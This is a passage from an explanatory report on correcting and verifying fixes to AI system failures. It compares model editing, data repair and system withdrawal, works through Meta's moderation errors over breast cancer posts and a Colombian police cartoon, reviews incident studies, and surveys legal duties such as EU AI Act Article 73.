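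Medical facts seem especially difficult to edit into a model. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) took exam questions that three models had answered wrongly and edited the right answers into the models. Most editing methods corrected fewer than half. The researchers also tested the models on off-topic questions they had got right before the edits. After being edited with ROME, the larger Llama model answered only about 62% of these correctly. In a medical product, that much damage would be worse than most of the errors a team might want to fix. Editing in an explanation along with the answer improved results by up to 11.3%.

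Editing a fact may also fail to change the model's answers to questions that use that fact as one step. *CaKE* (2025) explains that the model may look up the second step in a layer before or after the edit. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the same edit in more than one place. That raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, roughly doubling it, with some loss of precision and natural language quality.

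The most recent evidence is more encouraging. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang et al., 2026) argues that researchers have been testing edited models in the wrong setting. Most tests ask the model to complete a sentence, but people ask chatbots questions, and recent models can reason through the steps before they answer. When Ye and colleagues put two-step questions to edited models in an ordinary chat, ROME scored 65.8 out of 100 on Qwen3.5-9B. Most answers scored either full marks (57%) or zero (24%).

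In the same study, using MEMIT to change one fact about a subject also affected answers to other questions about that subject. On those questions, three models preferred the new answer to the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. An edit to the dose of paracetamol might therefore change the model's answers about its side effects. Ye and colleagues measured this effect with sentence completion, the method they criticize, so it may be smaller in a chat. Until someone measures it in chats, editing is a poor choice for safety information.

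### Correcting the data

Correcting the data can mean two very different jobs. If the model looks up documents, a team can repair them, or the code that prepares them, and the next answer will use the corrected version. Repairing the pharmacy chain's tables, for example, might take one engineer a month, with no retraining. The repair applies to every question that depends on a cut table, however the parent words it, because the model gets the corrected table before it writes an answer, but it doesn't fix errors that come from elsewhere.

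If the fault is in the training data or labels, the developer has to correct them and retrain the model. This is feasible for a risk score, as Epic showed with its revised sepsis model, but retraining a large language model costs so much that one complaint will seldom justify it. Arif and colleagues say that developers typically release major versions once or twice a year, so a correction may have to wait for the next one. Retraining can also create new faults, so the developer has to repeat all its tests.

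### Removing the feature or the system

Removing a feature protects users from failures that nobody has found yet, though how completely depends on what the team removes. If Cass had removed the part of the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa that composed answers, Tessa could not have composed any more weight-loss advice, whatever the user typed. Switching off a topic is less certain, because the software still has to recognize every question about it. A rule against answering questions about doses, for example, is a filter and can miss some of them.

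Withdrawing the whole system prevents every case of the failure. It takes minutes and little engineering work, but every user loses the service, including those it was helping. They may also turn to a worse source. For example, a parent who can't ask the pharmacy's chatbot at midnight may ask a general one that doesn't have the leaflet. Removal therefore makes most sense when the possible harm is serious or the benefit is small, and as a temporary way to prevent harm while the system is being repaired.

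### Strong and weak actions in hospitals

Hospitals have a way of comparing fixes that differ this much. In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted a ranking from workplace safety, and IHI's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* recommends it for investigating incidents. Actions are stronger the less they rely on people remembering to do the right thing:

- *Stronger* actions include simplifying a process and using tubes that staff physically cannot connect to the wrong device.
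- *Intermediate* actions include checklists, software changes and having two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently.
- *Weaker* actions include training, warning labels and new policies.

IHI advises investigators to propose at least one stronger or intermediate action in every investigation, and to use weaker ones as temporary or supporting measures. Hospitals often don't do this. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospital investigations, found that fewer than 7% of recommendations counted as strong. *Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, describes a patient who received the wrong dose of an antibiotic after unclear communication among staff. The investigators recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting, but didn't establish what had been unclear.

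Read literally, the ranking would put nearly every fix for a chatbot in the middle group, because nearly all of them are software changes. It is more useful to apply the underlying principle and ask how far the fix relies on the model behaving as hoped each time:

| Strength | Fixes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | System-prompt instruction, training on the reported example alone, editing a fact | The model may not comply, or may fail on a related question |
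| Intermediate | Output filter, fixed reply for a broad group of messages, training on many varied examples | They add a check or a broader change, but some cases still get through |
| Stronger | Correcting the data or labels, removing the feature, withdrawing the system | They remove the condition that produced the failure |

This placement is a judgement, and a blocked phrase doesn't fit it well. Like the special tubes, a blocked phrase works without anyone having to remember anything, but it works for only one input. The hospital ranking rates actions by how dependable they are, on the assumption that they cover the hazard. With AI systems, the team has to check coverage separately, and a blocked phrase has the weakest coverage of any fix.

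Retraining is a strong fix only if it works. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires at least one measure for each corrective action, to show either whether staff carried it out or whether it had the intended effect.

### Nine fixes for one wrong dose

The following table applies all nine fixes to the pharmacy chatbot, where the cause of the failure is still the cut tables. The failure is invented, and the entries are estimates based on how each fix works, not test results.

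The first four columns show whether the fix would stop a wrong answer. The first is the reported question, which asks how much paracetamol a four-year-old can have. The second says "toddler" instead, the third asks about ibuprofen for a six-year-old, and the fourth asks about a medicine with a reduced dose for the elderly. In the last column, a man writes "I'm a 30-year-old, how much paracetamol can I take?" The chatbot already gives him the right dose, but only by luck.

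| Fix | Reported question | "Toddler" | Ibuprofen, child | Reduced dose, elderly | Does the man still get his answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the exact question | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed reply to messages with "paracetamol" and "year-old" | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Instruction never to state a child's dose | Usually | Usually | Usually | No | Usually |
| Filter that holds back any reply with a dose | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | No |
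| Train on the reported question | Usually | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely | Perhaps not |
| Edit the stored dose | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps not |
| Repair the tables | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop composing answers and link to the leaflet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | He has to look it up |
| Withdraw the chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Training and editing work poorly here partly because the model takes its doses from the leaflet passages, so even if it had learned the right dose, it might still repeat the wrong one from the passage it was given. Training or editing could also teach the model to give the man a child's dose.

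Repairing the tables is the best fix because it addresses the assumed cause. If the leaflets had been intact and the model had ignored the ages in them, the repair would have changed nothing, and the instruction or the filter would have been a better choice. The chain could reasonably link to the leaflets on the first afternoon, repair the tables over the following month, and restore the composed answers only after testing them.

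## Checking that the fix held

After repairing a fault, a team usually tries the reported question again, gets a good answer and closes the case, but a patch that left the fault in place would pass the same test. A fix can also work at first and fail months later, after someone changes the model, its instructions or its documents. A team therefore needs several kinds of check, because each misses failures that another can find.

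### Five checks and their blind spots

Suppose the pharmacy chain has repaired the leaflet tables that made its chatbot give adult doses for children. It can save the pharmacist's question as a permanent test, along with the "toddler" version, the ibuprofen question and some questions the chatbot has always answered correctly. A pharmacist writes down what counts as a right answer to each, and the team runs all the tests before every change goes live. Software engineers call these regression tests. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the team needs to run each test many times.

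These tests cover only the questions somebody thought of. If engineers keep adjusting the chatbot until it passes, it may do well on the tests but little better elsewhere, so the team should keep some questions the engineers never see. The approved answers also need updating when medical advice changes.

A pharmacist can read a random monthly sample of the chatbot's real answers about doses to find failures nobody has reported. This check easily misses rare failures, since even 300 good answers are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. A tired reader can also miss a wrong dose in a well-written paragraph, which is a reason to have two people read at least some of the answers.

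Counting new reports of the same failure takes almost no effort, but a quiet period may be luck. If the chain used to receive an average of three such reports a month, arriving at random, it would still have a 5% chance of receiving none in a given month even if it had repaired nothing. At an average of one report every two months, that chance would be 61%, and the chain would need six silent months for equally strong evidence. As a rule of thumb, silence starts to be good evidence of a fix once the team would have expected three reports at the old rate. Even then, people may have stopped complaining or stopped using the chatbot, so the team should also check how many questions about doses the chatbot still receives.

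Some systems make decisions that people can appeal, such as removing a post. If many appeals succeed, something is probably wrong with the decisions. But many people never appeal, and the author of a dangerous post that the software wrongly left up has no reason to. The person reviewing an appeal may also repeat the original mistake.

Finally, the team can ask the pharmacist who sent the warning to test the system again. The pharmacist uses the public website, so this also shows whether the repair has reached it. If they know about the tables, they can also look for other leaflets that have them. One volunteer can try only a few questions, though, and "it looks fine now" is weak evidence if they were all about paracetamol.

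### A breast cancer post in Brazil

One public record, spanning almost six years, describes a fix involving breast cancer posts on Facebook and Instagram and what happened afterward. Most of it comes from the Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) set up to review its decisions about posts. The company must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can decline its broader recommendations.

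In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, although Facebook's rules allowed such pictures for breast cancer awareness. The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board. According to the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook learned of the error only because the Board took up the case. Facebook restored the post in early December, after the campaign had ended.

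Facebook then argued that the case was moot because both sides now agreed that the post should stay up. The Board rejected this, saying that the disagreement only had to exist when the user ran out of appeals within the company. Otherwise, it said, Facebook could avoid any review by correcting the error once the Board had found it. The ruling also mattered for other users, because Facebook had committed to act on identical posts in a similar context.

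Facebook had also asked the Board to consider the outcome and not whether software or a person had made the decision. The outcome was what mattered to the user. But restoring this post did not help other people with similar posts, on which the classifier would probably make the same mistake.

The Board and Meta also disagreed about the cause. The Board said the software had failed to recognize the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese. Meta denied this in *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* and blamed a shortage of examples, because Instagram had few breast cancer posts compared with nude images that broke the rules. It added that it couldn't exempt all posts containing the words because some people used them to get banned images past the software.

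It also said that it typically automates removals only when the software is at least as accurate as human reviewers. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't protect small groups of posts, because a classifier can be more accurate than reviewers on nudity overall and still much less accurate on pictures of breast cancer symptoms.

### What Meta changed

As a first step, the company began making sure in February 2021 that identical posts in a similar context stayed up, according to an update to Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020). This could help people who shared the same pink image, but not someone who made a new one.

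Later that year, Meta (2021) reported broader changes, first keyword-based improvements to its nudity detection and then, in the third quarter, a new model that estimated whether a nude image related to health. The keyword changes address the cause of the error that the Board described, while the new model addresses the cause that Meta gave. Both may have helped, but Meta has not published a test that measures their effects separately.

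Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* dates the improved text detection on Instagram to July 2021. It says that between 25 February and 27 March 2023, the improvements helped send to human review an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. A later Board decision gives Meta's figure for 21 March to 18 April 2023 as 1,000. Both numbers could be right, since the two periods overlap by only a week, but neither organization explains the difference.

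These figures are good evidence that the change had an effect, but they don't show how many of those posts the reviewers then allowed, or how many harmless posts the software was still removing. Both periods also fall in spring, but a fix for breast cancer posts most needs checking in October, when people presumably share far more of them and a wrongful removal does the most damage to a campaign.

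The Board had recommended an audit that could have filled these gaps. It asked Meta to continuously analyse a statistically representative sample of automated removals, reverse any mistakes and learn from them. Meta's reply in February 2021 did not mention the audit. In November, Meta combined this recommendation with the one to improve detection and marked both "Complete", but described only the work on detection.

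This table compares Meta's account of the main recommendations with the Board's. Meta's account comes from its 2021 update and its *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status list it updated in August 2026.

| Recommendation | Meta's account | Board's view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve detection of breast cancer posts with text on the image | Complete | Carried out |
| Continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals | Complete, as part of the item above | Not addressed |
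| Let users appeal to a person when software removes a post for nudity | Complete | Declined |
| Tell users when software made the decision | Complete | None given |
| Publish the number of automated removals and the share later reversed | Partly carried out, and complete | None given |

Meta and the Oversight Board disagree about appeals, but they may be describing the same practice. Meta says human reviewers handle most appeals, except when it is short of staff. Meta may consider that enough, but the Board wanted a guarantee. The Board's complaint about the audit is easier to verify, because Meta's update does not mention one. The Board lists the audit among the recommendations for which Meta has published nothing to show that it did the work. Meta may have run such audits privately.

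Meta also rewrote Instagram's guidelines to say that they allow nudity for breast cancer awareness. Publishing the reversal figures took longer, and Meta (2023) listed that recommendation among work it expected to take more than two years.

### Fifteen more removals

The errors continued. Before 2025, the Board had dealt with similar removals of health posts, including one about breast self-examination. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), the Board repeated its recommendations on detection and the audit in that case.

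The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (May 2025) describes 15 posts that Meta wrongly removed. Users in 11 countries posted them in October and November 2024, nine on Instagram and six on Facebook. Six were illustrations of symptoms that encouraged women to examine themselves, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four accompanied people's accounts of having breast cancer. Meta restored all 15 after the Board raised them. In its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025), Meta acknowledged the errors and said there would be no further updates to the case.

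It is tempting to conclude that the 2021 fix failed, but the number 15 can't establish that. The rate of wrongful removal depends on how many legitimate posts people shared and how many of those Meta removed, and neither number is public. The 15 are only the removals that reached the Board and that it chose to publish. Here are four possibilities, with invented totals:

| Legitimate breast cancer posts in the two months | Share wrongly removed if the 15 were the only errors | Share wrongly removed if there were 100 errors for each one published |
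|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.15% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015% | 0.15% |

The 15 posts are compatible with a rate of 15%, which would be a serious failure, and with one of 0.0015%, which would be an excellent result for software that judges photographs. The increase from one published case in 2020 to 15 in 2024 doesn't show that the problem grew, because the Board was new in 2020 and introduced these short decisions about admitted errors only in 2023. In Meta's favour, 15 is far fewer than the 1,000 or 2,500 posts a month that its improvements reportedly saved from automatic removal.

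The 15 cases do show that the problem had not disappeared, and that Meta's own appeals process had not corrected these errors before the Board raised them. A one-off mistake by a single reviewer might explain one such case, but it is unlikely to explain 15 in 11 countries.

It is harder to say whether they were recurrences in the strict sense. The symptom illustrations closely resemble the Brazilian post, but a picture of a tattooed scar may be removed for another reason, especially if the word "mastectomy" appears only in a hashtag. The Board did not say whether software or people removed each post. Meta's account of the improved text detection mentions only Instagram, so the improvement may not have applied to the six Facebook posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) mentions adjustments to nudity detection in the same quarter as the removals. Those adjustments could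 have undone part of the earlier fix, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

Meta could investigate these possibilities by running the 15 posts through its 2021 and 2024 software. To find the error rate, it would need a random sample of breast cancer posts from October, including those it left up, and reviewers who know the health exception to judge each removal. The Board credited Meta with better detection and accepted that some errors will occur at such a scale, but said the audit and human appeals still seemed necessary.

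### One cartoon and 215 appeals

In the breast cancer cases, a classifier had to judge new images. Meta also uses a simpler technique to find copies of images that people have already judged. Software converts an image into a string of data called a hash and stores the hash in a media-matching bank. When another post contains a matching image, the software applies the action Meta has set for that bank, such as removing the post or adding a warning. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts. Matching saves reviewers from judging the same image thousands of times, but it also repeats any mistake they make.

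In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which officers beat a person lying on the ground. Sixteen months later Meta's software removed the cartoon because a reviewer had mistakenly added it to an image bank for criminal organizations. Meta normally requires two reviewers to agree before adding an image to this type of bank, so either both were wrong or the safeguard didn't work. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence. Meta later accepted that the cartoon had broken neither rule.

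Meta had also removed other people's posts of the same cartoon. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 of these people appealed and 210 won. Yet the image stayed in the bank, where it would trigger the removal of the next copy. Each successful appeal restored only one post, so Meta had in effect patched the same error 210 times.

The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the Colombian user lost the post. A month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the image and removed it from the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the team responsible for doing so. Meta then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts.

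The 215 appeals understate the damage because they exclude everyone who didn't appeal. The Colombian post had only three views when Meta removed it, so its author could easily have missed the removal. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, which Meta said did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

The successful appeals, however, gave Meta far more evidence than it needed to recheck the cartoon. If reviewers wrongly restore a banned image 10% of the time and make their mistakes independently, only one banned image in 100,000 would win five appeals in a row. The real figure would be higher, because reviewers who misunderstand the same rule will make the same mistake. But a false alarm only means looking at one image again, so Meta could reasonably have rechecked the cartoon after the first five successful appeals.

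### From appeals to the bank

The Board recommended that Meta recheck images whose removal often leads to successful appeals, set time limits for doing so, and publish error rates for the banks under each rule. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* agrees to much of the first two. It describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching posts after a few successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of the total. Reviewers can then remove the image from the bank. They can also add a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies.

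Meta was also in the early stages of testing what it called a "hygiene sweep", a tool that uses appeals to find patterns in the causes of wrongful removals. This is closer to root-cause work than the circuit breaker, which deals with one image at a time, because a pattern across many images might show that reviewers misunderstand a rule or that the matching software confuses similar pictures. Neither tool can detect a mistake that nobody appeals.

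Meta said its teams already picked out images with high appeal rates in some established banks for possible review within 48 hours. It declined to set one time limit for all banks because they serve different purposes. In the August 2026 list, the recommendation to recheck images is complete, though only in part, and the one on time limits is in progress.

Meta refused to publish the banks' error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a fair point for users whose appeals succeed. But in the cartoon case, the later step corrected 210 posts without correcting the bank, and the bank's error rate is the kind of figure that would have exposed this.

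The Board later recommended a similar alarm for when Meta's list of banned symbols causes a spike in wrongful removals. It described this alarm as modelled on a system that Meta had built after the cartoon case, which suggests that Meta did build the alarm it had promised. In August 2025 Meta replied that it was still assessing whether the new one was feasible.

### New figures and new software

In January 2025 Meta announced changes to allow more speech on its platforms. It later said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta didn't explain how it had calculated this. Social Media Today added that a company that removes much less content will make fewer wrongful removals anyway.

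Meta's next measure avoids that problem. In December 2025 it began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* explains that reviewers label samples of content Meta has acted on, sometimes with two people judging each item and a third settling disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% and 92% by the middle of 2026. The share of wrong removals on Instagram therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8%.

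This resembles the audit the Board requested in 2021, and it is better than having no public error rate. But it combines all of Meta's rules and both human and automated decisions, so it reveals little about a subject as rare as breast cancer. Precision also covers only the posts Meta removed. A breast cancer charity would rather know what share of its legitimate posts will be removed, and calculating that also requires a count of the posts that stayed up.

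A short failure can also go unnoticed in an average. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025. Meta does not say which posts the bug affected. That quarter includes October, when some awareness campaigns run, and a few days of wrongful removals could ruin a campaign while barely changing the quarterly figure. In January 2026 Meta agreed to a Board recommendation that it disclose how it prevents wrongful removals during awareness periods, such as Eating Disorders Awareness Week, but that work was still in progress in August.

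Meanwhile, in the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find nudity on Facebook that its existing systems had missed, and the prevalence of banned nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta says its newer models also make fewer mistakes, and they may well be better at recognizing medical pictures. But Meta made its 2021 improvements to older software, and a system that catches more nudity could also flag more pictures of mastectomy scars. The Brazilian image and the 15 posts from 2024 would be useful first cases for a permanent test, which Meta could run on each new model before October.

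## Judging an organization's response from outside

When a chatbot stops giving a dangerous answer, people outside the organization may still need to know whether anyone fixed the cause. The practitioner who sent the warning wants to know, and so might a hospital about to renew its contract, a journalist or a regulator. Most of them can't see the logs or the code, but they can check some things themselves.

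### What an outsider can check

The five tests that distinguish a patch from a root-cause investigation still apply, though an outsider can run only parts of them. Anyone can ask a public chatbot the reported question again, reword it and try related topics. If the chatbot still fails on a related question, the fix didn't cover the whole problem. If it no longer fails on any of them, the organization may have repaired the cause, or it may have blocked a wider range of questions.

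This check is much stronger with a record from before the fix. Suppose a practitioner asks the system 20 related questions before sending the warning, saves the dated answers, and finds that eight are wrong. If only the reported answer has changed two months later and the other seven are still wrong, the organization has almost certainly patched just that answer. Without the earlier record, correct answers later prove little, because the system may never have gotten those questions wrong.

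Outsiders can't test every system this way. Checking a sepsis score requires patient records, which the hospital using the score has but a journalist doesn't. Checking a moderation classifier requires uploading posts that the platform may remove.

An outsider can also ask the organization which other inputs failed before the repair and which did not, since an organization that has found the cause should be able to say. If it changed the system's answer within an hour, it makes sense to repeat the question a month later.

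### Which documents to ask for

Ezell and colleagues recommend that a report of an incident give the exact version of the model and system, and any settings needed to reproduce the output, as long as these aren't sensitive. It should also include logs with private details removed. An outsider who wants to judge the whole response needs a few more documents:

| Document | What it can settle | A reason for caution |
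|---|---|---|
| Log of the reported output | What the user asked and what information the model received | The company may already have deleted it |
| Change log with dates and versions | What changed before the failure, and what the fix changed | An entry such as "quality improvements" explains nothing |
| Findings of the investigation | Whether anyone named a cause and tested it | The stated cause may be the most convenient one |
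| Test questions and results, before and after the fix | Whether related cases failed before and work now | Every question may repeat the reported wording |
| Count of similar complaints since the fix, and of uses | Whether the failure has come back | Complaints also fall when people stop using the system |
| Record of the decision to stop investigating | Who accepted the remaining risk, and why | Someone may have written it after the request arrived |

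A regulator can often demand such documents by law. A business customer can include a right to see them in the contract, which is easier to obtain before signing than after a failure. A journalist usually depends on the company's goodwill, leaks or court files, but can sometimes use freedom of information law if a public body bought the system.

An organization's refusal to share logs or details of a failure is weak evidence against it, because logs contain private conversations and a full account of a security hole could help attackers. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine a system under controlled conditions, for example at the developer's offices. Without such access, an outsider can fairly conclude that the organization has not shown that it looked for the cause. A journalist should report only that, and not claim that the organization never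 looked.

### Sixty-eight chatbot failures

An outsider might also want to know how organizations usually respond. The closest study is *RealHarm*, in which Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents, mostly from the AI Incident Database. They kept 68 in which a text-based system had failed and all or much of the conversation was public.

The researchers found no operational change in 69% of the 68 incidents (about 47). The organization patched the system in 19% (about 13) and shut it down in 12% (about 8). Even if the incidents had been a random sample of all chatbot failures, the true share of patches could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 30%.

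The incidents were not a random sample, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating the collection as a quantitative benchmark. They selected incidents that could harm the company running the chatbot, mainly its reputation, so a wrong answer that hurt a user without drawing public attention would not qualify. "No operational change" can only mean that no change became public. "Patching" seems to cover any modification short of a shutdown, so some of the 13 organizations may have found and fixed the cause.

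Such a count can miss how an organization handled earlier complaints. Le Jeune and colleagues correctly list Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, among the systems that went offline, which it did in May 2023. But a complaint about it seven months earlier had ended with someone deleting a sentence.

The researchers also tested whether existing filters would have caught the 68 failures. They ran ten moderation systems on the original conversations and on 68 rewritten versions in which the chatbot behaved well. The systems caught between 7 and 52 of the bad conversations, and only three caught more than half. The system that caught 52 also flagged 35 of the 68 good conversations. Microsoft's Azure filter caught 33 and flagged one good conversation.

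According to Le Jeune and colleagues, the filters missed bad conversations because most examined one message at a time or struggled with longer conversations, and none had a trusted source to check facts against. General-purpose language models did better as filters. GPT-4o caught 61 of the bad conversations and flagged five good ones, though it probably helped that its instructions listed the types of failure the researchers had drawn from these same incidents.

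All the researchers work for Giskard AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems and benefits if customers believe that filters alone won't protect them. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, which is possible because the conversations are public. The filters also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better. Still, an organization that responds to a warning by saying it has added a filter should be able to show that the filter catches the kind of failure reported.

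### Nearly 7,000 news reports

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied far more incidents in much less detail. They took 9,705 entries from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, a repository called AIAAIC, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. They used one news article to represent each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the responses each article reported and sorted them into 32 types, with up to five labels per entry. It classified 6,893 entries. For nearly all the others, it found no reported response or no AI incident.

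The researchers give separate results for the three collections, so each share is a range. The shares overlap because one article can report several responses.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action, including lawsuits | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Corrective or restrictive action, such as disabling a feature | 19.5% to 25.2% |
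| Avoidance or denial | 3.3% to 4.4% |

The seemingly encouraging share for investigations is weak evidence that organizations found root causes, because an announced investigation counts even if nobody finished it. GPT-5-mini also had only the category names, not their definitions, so it may have given the same label to a police inquiry and an engineer's search for a fault.

The label "corrective" is also misleading, because the category covers restrictions on a system, not corrective action in the quality-management sense. Retraining a model or repairing its safeguards falls under other categories, so the figure of about one in five to one in four is not the share of organizations that fixed something.

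Popchanovska and colleagues stress that they recorded the responses that articles reported, not whether organizations carried them out or whether the responses worked. In one example, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused the refund but said it would update the chatbot, and a tribunal later ordered it to pay him about C$812. The articles don't establish whether the airline made the update or, if it did, whether the update fixed more than that one answer. In another example, the technology site CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

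Using one article per incident also hides slow investigations. For the AI Incident Database, the researchers used each incident's first linked report, which would rarely include a cause that engineers found three months later. News coverage also distorts the share of each type of response. Lawsuits are public and make good stories, while an engineer's repair usually stays inside the company. Reporters cover flat denials but seldom silence, so the researchers think their figure for avoidance and denial is too low.

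### What incident records leave out

A more basic problem affects both studies. If a hospital heeds a nurse's warning and repairs its software before anyone is hurt, there is usually no incident to report. If a doctor warns of a danger that doesn't exist, people soon forget the warning. The collections therefore contain mostly correct warnings that nobody acted on well enough, along with many failures that nobody warned about.

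To find out whether patching leads to later harm, a researcher would need to know what share of patched warnings ended in a public failure, and what share of investigated warnings did. Incident records supply only the failures. Suppose a researcher finds 50 public failures that each followed an earlier warning. In 40 cases the organization had patched the first output, and in ten it had investigated. This looks damning for patches, but it depends on how many warnings there were in total, which the records don't show. All the numbers here are invented:

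| All warnings patched | All warnings investigated | Public failures after a patch | Public failures after an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 40 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| 400 | 600 | 40 (10%) | 10 (1.7%) |
| 1,600 | 100 | 40 (2.5%) | 10 (10%) |

All three rows are consistent with the same 50 failures. Patching looks as risky as investigating in the first row, six times as risky in the second, and a quarter as risky in the third. Nobody outside the organizations knows which row is closest to the truth.

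Even the full totals would not show whether patching causes harm. Organizations presumably investigate the warnings that worry them most, and the faults behind those warnings may be harder to fix. That alone could make investigated warnings end badly more often than patched ones, as in the third row. A fair comparison would need patched and investigated warnings of similar severity.

A regulator could collect better data by asking several companies for every warning they received in a given year, including those they rejected, and checking a random sample of the warnings two years later. US inspectors did something similar when they reviewed patient harm in hospitals, starting from a sample of patients instead of the hospitals' own incident reports.

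Until someone does this for AI, journalists can't responsibly use incident databases to claim that most companies patch warnings, or that a patch made a later injury more likely. They can still use the databases to find earlier reports about the same system. If a similar failure has been on record for a year, they can easily contradict a company that calls the new one unprecedented.

### Where the law requires a search for the cause

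Some organizations have a legal duty to look for a cause. An outsider who knows that a duty applies can ask whether the organization has met it. These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers it | Does it require a search for the cause? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US quality rule for medical devices | Device manufacturers, including makers of some software | A complaint or other sign that a device fails a requirement | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Yes, in its current form since February 2026 |
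| Medical device rules in Great Britain | Manufacturers of devices in every risk class | An incident that caused, or could have caused, death or serious harm to health | Yes | Yes, with stricter monitoring since June 2025 |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An incident that led to death or other serious harm | Yes | On paper since August 2026, but apparently without effect so far |
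| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | Yes | Yes, but signing is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models | A short list of critical safety incidents | No, only a report | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | A safety incident | No, only a report | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |

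The medical device rules are the most demanding. The current US rule adopts ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device manufacturers. A manufacturer must determine the causes of nonconformities and act to stop them recurring. It may decide not to investigate a complaint, but it must record its reasons. An FDA inspector can ask to see those reasons, and a hospital that buys the device could ask too.

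In Great Britain, an incident can count as serious even if nobody was hurt, as long as it could have led to death or serious harm. A doctor who shows that a symptom checker misses heart attacks therefore doesn't have to find a patient who died. The EU AI Act's definition is narrower. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly "leads to" death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

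### Article 73 and its delay

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a likely link to its AI system, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

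One clause bars the provider, before it informs the authorities, from any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. An engineer who overwrites the faulty version within an hour could destroy the evidence. The clause mentions investigations but not emergency fixes, so it is unclear whether it forbids a quick patch. Saving a copy of the faulty version first would avoid the problem.

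The duty in Article 73 does not seem to bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the article's original start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields, which include employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

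The regulation also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Together, these provisions appear to leave Article 73 with no system to apply to in December 2026, though a court or regulator could read them differently.

Even after 2028, Article 73 will add little for medical AI. It will require providers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. The EU's separate device rules will still cover harm to patients. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025. The Commission published a reporting template with the draft, which gives outsiders an idea of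 what providers will have to disclose to the authorities.

### General-purpose models

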